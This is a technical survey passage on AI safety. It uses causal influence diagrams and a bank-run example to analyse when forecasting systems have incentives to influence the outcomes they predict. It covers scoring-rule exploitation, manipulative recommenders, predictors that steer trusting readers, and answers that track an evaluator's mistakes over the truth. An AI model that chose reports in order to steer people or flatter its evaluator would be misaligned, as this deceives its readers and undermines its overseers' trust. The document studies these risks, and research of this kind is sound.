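The bank-run predictor meets this definition when it reports 1, which makes the chance of a run 0.946 and scores 0.892. Reporting 0.95 instead would lower the chance of a run to 0.928 and the score to 0.865. But if the run were guaranteed to happen exactly when it would have happened after a report of 1, reporting 0.95 would score 0.898, which is more than the predictor gets by reporting 1. The predictor therefore chooses 1 over 0.95 because reporting 1 makes a run more likely. It does not intend the fall in the share price, because guaranteeing the same fall after a report of 0.95 would not improve that report's score.

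Ward and colleagues proved that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive, so the two cannot be distinguished using the graph. The table below shows what can be.

| Variable | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive, intention | Impact incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | yes | no | no |
| Share price | no | no | yes |
| Run, forecast published | yes | yes | yes |
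| Run, forecast unread | yes | no | no |

*What the graph admits for each variable.*

An agent's intentions can still differ from its incentives in a given system. Intention depends on the agent's actual policy, which need not be optimal, and on its beliefs about the world. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game that rewards an agent for collecting a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far end of the level. When experimenters later put the coin directly in front of one trained agent, it continued to the end of the level as before. The game gave the agent an incentive to collect the coin, but the agent's behaviour suggests that it intended only to reach the end.

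This test infers intentions from whether behaviour changes once an outcome is guaranteed, and the inference can be wrong. Ward and colleagues report that GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. More likely, the added sentence led GPT-4 to recognise the request as dangerous.

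Carey proposes a second version of intention that is closer to the incentive. It keeps the chosen policy but gives the variable the value it would have had under an alternative policy. The score must then fall to the alternative policy's own score or lower, whereas an instrumental control incentive requires only that the score change. The bank-run predictor also meets this stricter condition. If depositors react as though the report were 0.1, the predictor's actual report of 1 scores −0.8, below the 0.82 it would get by reporting 0.1.

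### Hard cases

**Influence that lowers the score.** The definition uses "≠" rather than "<", so it also covers influence that lowers the score. Ward and colleagues write that the optimal policy may "benefit (or suffer)" from control over the variable. Suppose a high forecast prompts the central bank to rescue the troubled bank, so that the chance of a run after a report of p is 0.55 − 0.5p. The best report is 0.4, which leads to a chance of 0.35 and a score of 0.54. If the chance would have been only 0.1 without any publicity, an unread predictor would have scored 0.82, so being read lowers this predictor's score. The outcome still has an instrumental control incentive. If we still score the report of 0.4 but let the central bank react as if it had read 1, the chance of a run falls to 0.05 and the score rises to 0.66. The incentive therefore shows that influence over the outcome affects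 the score, but not that the predictor is better off with that influence.

An instrumental control incentive on a variable need not favour any particular value of that variable. Suppose readers make every forecast come exactly true, so that f(p) = p. Reports of 0 and 1 then both earn the maximum score of 1. Whichever of these the predictor chooses, the score would fall to 0 if depositors reacted as if they had read 0.5. The predictor therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the outcome under every optimal policy, even though one of these policies guarantees a run and another prevents it.

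A variable has no instrumental control incentive if only some optimal policies exploit it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender that gets a utility of 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. It observes whether the user prefers comedy or drama, and it does equally well with a helpful policy of showing what the user prefers or a manipulative policy of showing something addictive. We can add a node for the user's craving, which only addictive content produces and which makes the user watch. Removing the craving would stop the user from watching under the manipulative policy but not under the helpful one. Because the condition must hold for every optimal policy, the craving has no instrumental control incentive. But the utility function doesn't favour the helpful policy over the manipulative one, so the absence of an incentive doesn't guarantee that the recommender will behave well.

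A graph can admit the incentive even when the model lacks it. When deposit insurance keeps everyone calm, the path D → R → Y → U is still in the graph, but the two sides of the condition are equal, as they are for an unread forecast.

The incentive can also vanish when readers react strongly. Suppose they always do the opposite of what the newspaper predicts, so that the chance of a run after a report of p is 1 − p. The best report is 0.5, and it scores 0.5 whether or not a run happens, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the outcome. The readers have still changed the forecast, because without them the predictor would have reported 0.3 for the same bank. The definition holds the optimal report fixed and varies the outcome, so it can miss an influence that has already determined which report is optimal.

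## Which forecasting set-ups admit the incentive

The published bank-run forecast admits an instrumental control incentive on the run because the report can affect the score by influencing the run. Other forecasting set-ups remove this causal path or route it through different variables.

The path test depends on drawing the right arrows. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, say that a directed path should generally lead from one node to another if and only if an outside intervention on the first could affect the second. For a forecaster, such an intervention would be secretly swapping the report for a different one before anyone sees it. Anything the swap could change belongs downstream of D. The score is always downstream, so the verdicts below leave it out.

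### Labels that the answer cannot change

In supervised learning, a system trains on inputs paired with correct answers, called labels. A bank-run predictor can learn this way from old cases. It reads a bank's accounts from 1990, gives a probability, and earns a score for how well that matches whether a run followed. The diagram is the standard one without the readers:

C → E → D → U, C → Y → U

As with the unread forecast, no arrow leads from the answer to the label Y, so the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on the label.

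The label can come after the answer, as long as the answer cannot affect it. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's weather does not affect the weather. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) recommends questions of this kind for any system whose answers people will see.

Everitt and colleagues put theorem proving in the same class, because a program can check a proposed proof. The checker's verdict depends on the proof, so the graph admits an incentive to influence the verdict. But if the checker is sound, the system can get a pass only by writing a valid proof.

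### Answers that people read in time to act

In their other 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues draw the standard question-answering system with four nodes:

Query → D → U, Query → U, D → Y → U

The query has its own arrow to the score because an answer that is right for one question may be wrong for another. The arrow D → Y stands for everything people do after reading the answer. Adding a separate node R for the readers' actions gives the bank-run path D → R → Y → U, and the graph admits the same incentives on the readers' actions and the outcome. It admits no incentive on the query, because the query comes before the answer.

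The same model can fit the supervised-learning diagram on some data and this one on other data. For example, a bank may use a model to estimate the risk that borrowers will default. The labels on old loans are fixed, but on new loans a high predicted risk may lead the bank to charge more interest, which makes default more likely (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*). If the bank scores the model on the new loans, the diagram contains the path D → interest rate → default → U.

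The path is the same whether readers make a forecast come true or prevent it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital model. A high predicted risk of readmission prompts follow-up care, which may keep the patient out of hospital. A high predicted risk of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which can cause the death. If the hospital scores either model on the patient's outcome, the path runs from the prediction to the patient's care, then to the outcome, and then to the score.

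Most of the theory of scoring rules assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that makes this assumption explicitly.

Training on open questions, as Han and colleagues do, can fall under either diagram. The supervised-learning diagram applies if the forecasts never leave the training software. If the developers publish the forecasts while the events are still open, training itself may reward the predictor for influencing those events.

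Some questions are harmless even though the path is present. Suppose the newspaper's predictor can only answer "run" or "no run", and scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Without any answer, the chance of a run is 0.3. The answer "no run" lowers the chance to 0.2, and the answer "run" raises it to 0.6. Answering "no run" therefore scores 0.8 on average and answering "run" scores 0.6, so "no run" is the best answer, as it would be if nobody read the prediction. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* calls such questions "top answer preserving".

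The run still has an instrumental control incentive in this example, because the average score for answering "no run" falls from 0.8 to 0.4 if depositors react as if they had read "run". But this influence does not change the predictor's answer. It would if the answer "run" raised the chance of a run to 0.95, because the predictor would then score best by announcing a run that was otherwise unlikely. According to the same paper, questions like this are the worst to ask.

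### Frozen predictors and the "as if" reading

Many forecasting systems train only on questions that have already resolved. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trains a 14-billion-parameter language model using the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the predicted probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trains a research agent on 2,113 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Each question has a cutoff date 7 to 90 days before it resolved, and the agent may use only information from before the cutoff. This keeps the outcome out of the evidence, and the agent answers too late to affect the outcome. The supervised-learning diagram therefore applies during training.

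Suppose the developers now freeze the system's parameters and publish its answers, which people read and react to. At least three causal influence diagrams can represent this situation, and they differ on whether the system has an incentive to influence what it predicts.

- **The training diagram.** This has no arrow from the report to the readers, so it admits no incentive on the outcome.
- **The deployment diagram without a score.** The path D → R → Y is present, but nobody rewards a frozen system, so there is no utility node. The diagram admits no incentives at all. It also makes every policy equally good, so it cannot help to predict what the system will report.
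- **The deployment diagram with the training score attached.** The path D → R → Y → U is back, and with it the incentive on the readers' actions and the outcome.

Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and Legg choose the training diagram. They hold that a deployed system keeps acting as if its answer did not affect the label, whether or not it does. They concede that the utility of a frozen system is "a kind of fiction", but argue that it still predicts behaviour. They are taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, predicting what a system will do by treating it as an agent with goals.

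The intentional stance is not enough to support the claim. An agent that still pursued its training score, and had learned that people now read its reports, would fit the third diagram. The "as if" reading also assumes that the system carries over the causal structure of its training, in which no arrow runs from report to outcome.

This assumption makes a large difference in the bank-run example. Training on old cases with similar accounts favours a report of 0.3, which is the best report if nobody reads it. Once depositors read it, the chance of a run is 0.246. A system that maximised the same score but allowed for how depositors react would report 1, which would raise that chance to 0.946. Both systems could give identical answers to every training question, because nobody read those answers.

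Rubi and Johannes make a general version of this objection in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. They argue that if no answer in the training data affected an outcome, the data cannot determine how the system will behave when its answers do affect outcomes. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) lists this underspecification as one of four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence without anyone deliberately training it to.

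Rubi and Johannes also argue that training may favour the harmless policy of reporting the estimate because it is simpler. Any good forecaster has to estimate probabilities, but working out which report would score highest takes further computation. That computation doesn't raise the score in training, because the honest report is already the best one.

This makes the "as if" reading plausible, but that reading is a claim about how training generalises, which the path test cannot establish. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) also proposes training on a fixed dataset without feedback from deployed answers, but it gives a separate argument that such training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.

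A frozen system can cause harm without any incentive to do so. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a navigation system trained on past traffic may send so many drivers down the fastest road that it becomes congested. The hospital's mortality model can contribute to deaths even if it was trained only on old records. But if the developers add the new cases to the next version's training data, the deployed model's answers do affect a training score, as a later section discusses.

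### Effects that never reach the score

A forecast of rain may keep people away from an outdoor concert without affecting the rain. The audience's decisions are then a side effect, like the bank's share price in the earlier example, and the graph admits no instrumental control incentive on them or on the rain.

Whether a set-up admits the incentive depends on the question as well as the audience. If the organisers ask the same system to predict attendance and publish its answer, the path becomes D → R → attendance → U. The same people read the forecast, but their decisions about whether to attend now affect the score.

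Designers can sometimes avoid the path by asking about an earlier date. A forecast of rising Covid-19 cases may lead a government to impose restrictions, which then reduce cases. Boeken and colleagues mention a 2021 project by Bracher and colleagues that forecast cases only over short periods, so that new restrictions would have little time to affect them. The forecast could still influence policy, but most of the effect would come after the date used for scoring. If any effect comes before that date, the arrow stays in the graph, which still admits the incentive, however weak.

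### Two questions about the same bank

Suppose the newspaper asks its predictor two questions. One is whether the bank made a loss last quarter. The books are closed, so the answer cannot affect the result. The other is whether there will be a run next week. Depositors read the answer about the loss, and the predictor takes that answer into account when it forecasts the run. With subscripts for the two questions, the important arrows are

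D₁ → U₁, Y₁ → U₁, D₁ → R → Y₂ → U₂, D₁ → D₂ → U₂, Y₂ → U₂

To apply the single-decision criterion to D₁, we fix the rule for D₂ (report the true probability of a run) and treat D₂ as an ordinary chance node. Everitt and colleagues mention this method. If the predictor maximises the sum of its two scores, D₁ has a path to U₂ through the depositors and the run. The graph therefore admits an incentive to influence both, even though D₁, the answer about the loss, cannot affect the loss itself. It also admits an incentive to influence the later answer, D₂.

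Suppose the chance of a loss is 0.5, and the chance of a run is 0.6 times the probability of a loss that the newspaper prints. Nobody reads the run forecast. An honest report of 0.5 about the loss scores 0.5 on average and leads to a run with probability 0.3. The run forecast then scores 0.58 on average, for a total of 1.08. If the predictor reports 0.31 instead, it loses 0.072 on the first question. But the chance of a run falls to 0.186, which makes the run easier to predict and gains 0.117 on the second question. This raises the total to about 1.125, the highest the predictor can get.

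If the predictor chose each answer only for that answer's own score, it would report 0.5. Rubi and Johannes call such a predictor myopic. Its diagram for D₁ omits U₂, so the path to the run no longer ends in a utility node. Rubi and Johannes think myopia may well be the default result of training in which answers do not affect other questions, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

A later answer can also influence the outcome of an earlier forecast. Suppose the predictor has forecast a run on a bank with probability 0.9 and is then asked about the bank's profits. If depositors will read the new answer before they decide whether to withdraw their money, a gloomy answer could help the earlier forecast come true.

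An answer may also affect which questions people ask next. Rubi and Johannes point out that a system maximising its total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, whereas one minimising its total error would do best if nobody asked it anything more. The two Polymarket-style rewards above differ in this way. For a single question, 1 − (p − y)² and −(p − y)² favour the same report. Over a series, an extra question can't lower the total under the first reward and can't raise it under the second. Neither system can exploit this during training on a fixed set of questions.

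### Scores based on a record or a judgement

A score can only use an outcome that somebody or something has recorded. If M is the record, the bank-run path becomes

D → R → Y → M → U

and the graph admits an incentive on the record as well as on the readers' actions and the run. If the person keeping the record sees the forecast, there is also a shorter path, D → M → U, which does not need any depositors.

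Suppose that depositors never see the forecast, and that next week the probability of a clear run on the bank is 0.2, of ordinary business 0.6, and of an unclear case 0.2. An editor who has not seen the forecast records half of the unclear cases as runs. The predictor's best report is then 0.3, which scores 0.58 on average. Another editor records unclear cases as runs if the report was above 0.5 and as ordinary business otherwise. With this editor, the predictor can report 0.2 and score 0.68 on average. Its report influences the record but not what happens at the bank.

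Some designs base the reward on a judgement instead of the outcome. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues describe debate, in which two systems propose answers, argue against each other, and get a reward for convincing the user. It is meant for questions such as how best to deal with climate change, where waiting a century to check the answer is impractical. The path from a system's statements to its reward runs through the user's judgement, so the graph admits an incentive to influence that judgement, but not the future climate, which does not affect the reward. The designers want the systems to influence the user by arguing well, but misleading arguments can influence the user's judgement through the same path.

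Han and colleagues mention a forecasting system from UniPat AI that trains on live questions but rewards agents according to a rubric for how they work, not directly on the outcome. If the outcome doesn't affect the rubric's rating, the agents have an incentive to influence the rating instead of the outcome.

### Two chains of arrows

A graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the outcome only if one chain of arrows leads from the report to the outcome and another leads from the outcome to the score. A counterfactual oracle, discussed in a later section, breaks one chain or the other each time it makes a prediction.

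| Design | Path found | Variables with a control incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that the answer cannot change | D → U only | none |
| Answer read before the outcome is settled | D → R → Y → U | readers' actions, outcome |
| Frozen predictor, training diagram | D → U only | none |
| Frozen predictor, deployment diagram with training score | D → R → Y → U | readers' actions, outcome |
| Answer affects only unscored variables | D → R, with no path on to U | none |
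| Two questions, scores added | D₁ → R → Y₂ → U₂; D₁ → D₂ → U₂ | readers' actions, second outcome, second answer |
| Two questions, each answer chosen for its own score | D₁ → U₁ only | none |
| Recorded outcome that readers can affect | D → R → Y → M → U | readers' actions, outcome, record |
| Judge sees the answer, outcome out of reach | D → M → U | judgement |

*What the graph admits for each design, leaving out the score itself.*

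## Wanted responses and unwanted control in the same forecaster

A newspaper wants its bank-run forecast to change when the bank's loans go bad, but it does not want the predictor to gain by causing or preventing a run. The designer can check for both properties on one graph. For the response test, the designer checks whether the report D responds to the causes C of the outcome through the evidence E, which requires the path C → E → D in the minimal reduction. For the control test, the designer checks that there is no instrumental control incentive on the outcome Y, which is guaranteed if no directed path D → … → Y → … → U leads through the outcome to the predictor's utility U.

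The graph is better suited to the control test, because it can prove that an incentive is absent but not that one is present. Response incentives can also be good or bad, depending on what the system responds to. Everitt and colleagues want a system to respond when someone tells it to switch off, but they usually don't want it to respond to a job applicant's gender.

The control test must also cover close substitutes for the outcome. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) warns that the lack of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose the newspaper scored its predictor on the total that depositors withdraw by Friday. The run itself might then not lie on any path to the score, but a predictor that gained by encouraging withdrawals would still cause runs.

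### Two separate arrows

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes two ways to do well when predictions have consequences. A firm whose predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour can only learn to predict that behaviour, while a firm with more power may also benefit from steering people towards more profitable behaviour. In the standard diagram, learning corresponds to the arrow E → D and steering to D → R. Deleting D → R removes the control incentive on the run but keeps the response to the loans, whereas deleting E → D removes the response and keeps the control incentive.

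The reaction function used so far holds for only one state of the accounts. *Drift*, a simpler model from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022), makes it easy to compare two. Let q be the chance of a run if nobody reads the forecast. After a report of p, the chance becomes

αp + (1 − α)q

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast pulls the outcome towards itself. As before, let q be 0.1 when the accounts look sound and 0.5 when they look shaky, with both equally likely. With α = 0.25, the highest-scoring reports are these:

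| Arrows in place | Report, sound accounts | Report, shaky accounts | Response to the loans | Control incentive on the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E → D and D → R | 0 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| E → D only | 0.1 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| D → R only | 0.2 | 0.2 | no | yes |
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | no | no |

With both arrows in place, the predictor responds to the accounts but exaggerates. When the accounts look sound, a report of 0.1 would match the chance of a run after publication and would score 0.82. A report of 0 lowers that chance to 0.075 and scores 0.85, so the predictor reports 0, which is too low. The response test does not detect this. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a graph shows only whether a system has an incentive to respond, not whether it will respond appropriately.

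Strong influence can eliminate the response while both arrows remain. If α is 0.5 and q is 0.4 when the accounts are shaky, the best report is 0 whatever the accounts show, because the predictor gains more by calming depositors than by distinguishing a sound bank from a shaky one. Deleting D → R would restore the response, with reports of 0.1 for sound accounts and 0.4 for shaky ones.

### A predictor that observes its readers' trust

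Suppose the predictor also observes T, how much depositors trust the newspaper, perhaps from a survey. This observation adds the arrow T → D to the diagram, and because trust affects how depositors act, we also add T → R. The path T → R → Y → U is open given the report and the accounts, so T is requisite and the graph admits a response incentive on T. But the predictor could respond to T for very different reasons.

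Trust in the newspaper may simply be evidence of how likely a bank run is. Perhaps people who distrust the newspaper also distrust banks, and withdraw their money at the first rumour whatever the newspaper prints. If the chance of a run is 0.5 when trust is low and 0.1 when it is high, the best reports are 0.5 and 0.1, and both are correct.

Trust may instead indicate how far a report will move people. Suppose the chance of a run if nobody reads the report is 0.3 at either level of trust, with α = 0 when trust is low and α = 0.5 when it is high. A report of 0.3 would be exactly right in both cases and would score 0.58. But when trust is high, the predictor does better by reporting 0, which lowers the chance of a run to 0.15 and scores 0.7. The predictor uses its knowledge of trust only to decide when an inaccurate report will score higher.

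If both levels of trust are equally likely, observing T raises the average score by 0.08 when trust is evidence and by 0.05 when it is a guide to steering. T is therefore material in both models, which also have the same graph. We can tell them apart by working out the best reports for a forecast that nobody reads. These stay at 0.5 and 0.1 in the evidence model, but become 0.3 at both levels of trust in the steering model. Making this comparison requires the models' functions as well as their graph.

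It can also mislead, because an accurate forecaster sometimes has to allow for its readers' reactions. In the earlier example of a central bank that may rescue the troubled bank, suppose the chance of a run after a report of p is still 0.55 − 0.5p if the central bank trusts the newspaper, but 0.55 if it does not. The self-consistent report is about 0.37 with trust and 0.55 without it, so a forecaster that aimed only for accuracy would still respond to T. The highest-scoring report is 0.4 with trust and 0.55 without it. Trust therefore lowers the highest-scoring report by 0.15 and the self-consistent report by about 0.18, so in this case maximising the score weakens the response to trust.

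Carey and colleagues leave to future work a version of response incentives that considers only particular paths. It would probably not help here, because trust reaches the report only through the arrow T → D in all these models. The models differ in why responding to trust benefits the predictor, which depends on what happens after the report. The newspaper could hide T from the predictor, but the predictor would lose useful evidence, and other inputs such as circulation figures might reveal T anyway.

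Trust also depends on past forecasts. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues, 2024) models people who decide whether to contribute to a shared goal, such as containing an epidemic. If too few in a group contribute, everyone in it risks a loss. Each person's trust in the predictor rises when it forecasts the neighbours' behaviour better than that person does.

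When Góis and colleagues train the predictor to increase cooperation, one part of the training signal favours accuracy, which keeps trust high, and the other favours steering people who already trust the predictor. In a chain of three people, the best policy in some settings lets trust fall while it steers them, then restores trust by correctly forecasting something they did not expect. Accurate forecasts from such a system serve partly to increase its later influence.

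### Tracking the evaluator instead of the truth

A score can also reward a response to what an evaluator believes. Friedl and colleagues analyse this problem with their weather reporter. With Q for the question and M for the three measurements, the diagram is

Y → M → D, Q → D, M → U, Q → U, D → U

Sunshine, Y, has no arrow to the score U because the developers do not observe it. They can check an answer about temperature against the thermometer reading. To check an answer about sunshine, they need an evaluator to infer it, and the evaluator's belief B takes the place of the truth:

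Y → M → B → U, D → U

This diagram still passes the response test, because sunshine affects the answer through the measurements. But the test cannot show whether the answer follows the sunshine or the evaluator's opinion about it.

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the system considers most likely. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee repeats one of their mistakes, the call is honest but not truthful. Another referee wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes and overrules a correct report. That call is also honest, but the error comes from a false model of the world rather than poor information.

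They prove that honest and truthful policies coincide if the observations determine the right answer and the system is capable enough. They call a system capable if it scores close to the optimum even when its environment changes, which requires a good causal model.

Correct feedback can reward honesty even when the observations leave the answer uncertain. Suppose an infallible video review checks every call after the match, and the referee earns a point for each correct one. The referee then does best by making the call that seems most likely to be right, which is the honest call even when it turns out to be wrong.

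The effect of an evaluator's mistakes depends on whether the system can predict them. A mistake is learnable if, given what the system observes, the evaluator's most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Friedl and colleagues prove that if learnable mistakes occur in training, every fully capable system will give the evaluator's answer instead of its own. Random mistakes need not have this effect.

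For example, suppose the newspaper asks its predictor whether a bank's loans are bad, and an auditor judges the answer. The evidence makes it 80% likely that the loans are bad. If the auditor is wrong at random one time in ten, the verdict will be "bad" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, so "bad" is still the best answer. But suppose the auditor approves any loans that a famous firm has vouched for. A predictor that sees the firm's signature then does best to answer "sound", even though it has strong evidence that the loans are bad.

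Random mistakes do more damage when the predictor reports probabilities, a case the theorems of Friedl and colleagues do not cover. Under the quadratic score, the predictor does best by reporting the probability that the auditor's verdict will be "bad". It should therefore report 0.74, even though it assigns bad loans a probability of 0.80.

The theorems about capable systems also assume that nothing the answer affects lies on the way to the score. The published bank-run forecast breaks this assumption, because the depositors' actions and the run both lie between the report and the score. In the original bank-run example, feedback about whether a run happened could be perfectly correct and still favour a report of 1 over every self-consistent report. Designers therefore need to deal with control before they count on correct feedback to reward honesty. (Even then, as a later section explains,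 another theorem of Friedl and colleagues rules out a guarantee that training will produce an honest system.)

### Influence as the purpose of a forecast

Some researchers do not consider influence a fault. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that people consult a forecaster because they want its answer to inform them, and therefore to influence them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this influence "a feature, not a bug" because we predict disease to cure it and poverty to alleviate it.

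Heitzig also objects to asking a forecaster what would happen if nobody learned its answer. Once someone has read the answer, that premise is false, so the answer may not describe what will actually happen. In the central bank example, the correct answer is 0.55. If the newspaper prints it and the central bank trusts it, the chance of a run falls to 0.275.

The control test does not treat all influence as a defect, so this argument, though good, does not count against it. For example, the test ignores the side effects that Carey's impact incentives cover. A newspaper can want its forecasts to have an impact. The complaint is about a predictor that chooses its report because the report's influence improves its score. In the original bank-run example, printing 0.3 (the estimate for when the forecast goes unread) and printing 1 both influence depositors, but the complaint applies only to printing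 1.

The control test flags some predictors that the complaint doesn't cover. In the yes-or-no bank-run question, for example, a predictor can have an instrumental control incentive and still give the same answer it would give if nobody read it.

Heitzig worries about a predictor choosing between several self-consistent answers. For example, a founder might ask how likely her startup is to succeed, when her investors will also read the answer. Their reaction would make either 0.1 or 0.9 accurate once the system announced it. Nothing in the question favors either answer, so a system that picks one is making a decision about the founder's future. Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities chosen by a fixed rule, which a later section discusses.

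Requiring forecasts to be accurate after publication does not solve this problem. Perdomo proves that a learning algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that stay calibrated however people react to them, but also that such forecasts can be useless. If depositors react so that the chance of a run always equals the published forecast, a newspaper that prints 0.5 for every bank is always right about that chance. But its forecasts don't help readers tell which banks will fail, and they earn the lowest expected score of any report.

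A predictor can also do harm when it isn't optimized to steer anyone. Góis and colleagues study one that is repeatedly retrained on what people did in the previous round, without accounting for its own influence. In a fully connected group that trusts it completely, people contribute only if the forecast implies that exactly one more contributor is needed. If the group is large and the first forecasts are random, cooperation almost always collapses within two rounds, and the predictor then correctly forecasts that nobody will contribute.

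Góis and colleagues relate this result to a dispute described by the philosopher Khosrowi. On the "mitigation" view, modellers should build people's reactions into the model and aim for stable, accurate predictions. On the "appraisal" view, they should also judge a model by its effects, such as the deaths a pandemic forecast prevents. Appraisal requires modellers to make value judgements, such as how to weigh public health against individual freedom. But choosing accuracy can also reflect moral values, and in this model it leaves the group worse off.

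## How strong the incentive is and which way it pushes

The path test does not show how much a predictor could gain by influencing the outcome, or whether it would do better by causing a bank run or preventing one. Both depend on the readers' reaction function f and the scoring rule.

### Why proper scores favour predictable outcomes

For a yes-or-no question, let G(p) be the expected score of a report p that turns out to be exactly right. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery, which shows that the strictly proper rules are those of the form

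S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p)

where G is a strictly convex curve (one that bends upwards everywhere) and g(p) is its slope at p. The report picks out the tangent to the curve at p, and the expected score is the height of that tangent at the true probability q. A tangent to a convex curve touches it at one point and lies below it everywhere else, so if q is fixed, the predictor does best by reporting q.

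A strictly proper scoring rule rewards honesty because G(p), the expected score of an honest forecast, is strictly convex. A strictly convex function cannot be constant, so honest forecasts of some probabilities have higher expected scores than others. Under the quadratic score, G(p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p), which is one minus the earlier penalty for uncertainty and is lowest at p = 0.5.

When the report affects the outcome, q = f(p). As the report rises, the expected score then changes at the rate

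g′(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)g(p)

where a prime marks the slope of a function. The first term pulls the report towards the probability it produces. The second is the gain or loss from moving the outcome. At a best report strictly between 0 and 1 the two cancel, which for the quadratic score gives

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 0.5)

The error in the best report is the strength of the readers' response multiplied by the report's distance from one half. The best report is too extreme if readers follow the forecast, so that f′ is positive, and too close to one half if they react against it. In the earlier central bank example, f′ is −0.5, and the best report of 0.4 is 0.05 higher than the resulting chance of a run.

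The effect on the outcome is easier to predict. Inaccuracy lowers the score, so an inaccurate report can beat a self-consistent one only if it leads to a chance of a run at which G is higher. In the central bank example, the chance falls from about 0.37 under the self-consistent report to 0.35 under the inaccurate one. That is further from one half, even though the inaccurate report is closer to one half than the self-consistent one.

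### The best report is rarely self-consistent

A report is performatively optimal if no other report has a higher expected score once readers have reacted. It is performatively stable if, given the probabilities it produces, no other report would have a higher expected score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable reports are exactly the self-consistent ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither property implies the other in general, and they consider the optimum typically more desirable because it gives the lowest loss. Oesterheld and colleagues treat self-consistency as the standard of honesty. Self-consistency is the better standard for a published forecast, because readers care about the score only as a measure of accuracy.

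Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper rule guarantees that the two coincide, even when there is only one self-consistent report. The proof starts with readers who make every forecast come true, so that f(p) = p. Choose any report p* strictly between 0 and 1. Because G is not flat, some other report p′ scores higher. Now pull the reaction function slightly towards p*:

f(p) = (1 − δ)p + δp*

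Only p* is self-consistent now, but if δ is small enough, p′ still scores higher. For example, with p* = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, a report of 0.3 has an expected quadratic score of 0.58. A report of 0 leads to a 0.03 chance of a run and has an expected score of 0.94.

A second theorem shows that such cases are typical. Suppose the score is twice differentiable and f is a randomly drawn smooth curve whose value and slope at each point have a bounded joint probability density, so that no exact combination of the two has a positive probability. Then, with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both optimal and self-consistent. At a self-consistent report, the first term in the rate of change is zero, so the report can be optimal only if the second term is zero too. This happens only if the readers' response has a slope of zero at that report or the report is at the minimum of G.

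The theorem's assumptions exclude readers who are known to ignore the forecast, such as fully insured depositors. The theorem also doesn't cover reports of 0 and 1, which can be both optimal and self-consistent.

### How large the error can be

For a differentiable score and reaction function, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an optimal report p satisfies

||p − f(p)|| ≤ L_f L_G / γ

- **||p − f(p)||** is the straight-line distance between the reported probabilities and those that result. With two outcomes, it is √2 times the error in the reported chance of a run.
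- **L_f** is the fastest rate at which the resulting probabilities change as the report changes. It measures how responsive the readers are.
- **L_G** is the steepest slope of G, which limits what the predictor can gain by shifting the outcome.
- **γ** is the smallest curvature of G. The larger it is, the faster the cost of an inaccurate report grows.

For a yes-or-no question under the quadratic score, the error in the reported chance is at most L_f/2, where L_f is the maximum slope of f. In the original bank-run example, f is steepest near p = 0.53, where its slope is about 1.25, so the bound is 0.62, which is nearly useless. A sharper version of the theorem uses the slopes at the optimal report. In this example the optimal report is 1, where the slope of f is 0.265, so the bound is 0.13. The actual error is 0.054.

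If L_f is below 1, only one report is self-consistent, and the optimal report lies within L_f L_G / ((1 − L_f)γ) of it. This bound becomes useless as L_f approaches 1, and no proper score allows a better one. Oesterheld and colleagues construct readers for whom f(p) = 0.97p + 0.024 up to p = 0.8, after which f stays at 0.8. The only self-consistent report is 0.8, with a quadratic score of 0.68. The optimal report is 0, which leads to a 0.024 chance of a run and scores 0.952. This forecast is wrong by only 2.4 percentage points, but it makes a likely run very unlikely. Checking forecasts for accuracy would therefore miss most of the influence.

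### Simulated errors

Oesterheld and colleagues computed optimal reports for many reaction functions to see how large the errors are within these limits. For yes-or-no questions, they used straight lines with slopes from 0 to 1 and varied the self-consistent report. Under the quadratic score, the largest error at each slope matched the bound up to a slope of 0.5, where it reached 25 percentage points. The largest error fell at higher slopes because readers who follow the forecast closely make even extreme reports nearly true.

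The logarithmic score did better, with a bound of about 0.22 times the slope instead of 0.5 times. The simulated errors again reached this bound for slopes up to 0.5. But for events that are nearly certain or nearly impossible, the errors remained large when measured in log odds.

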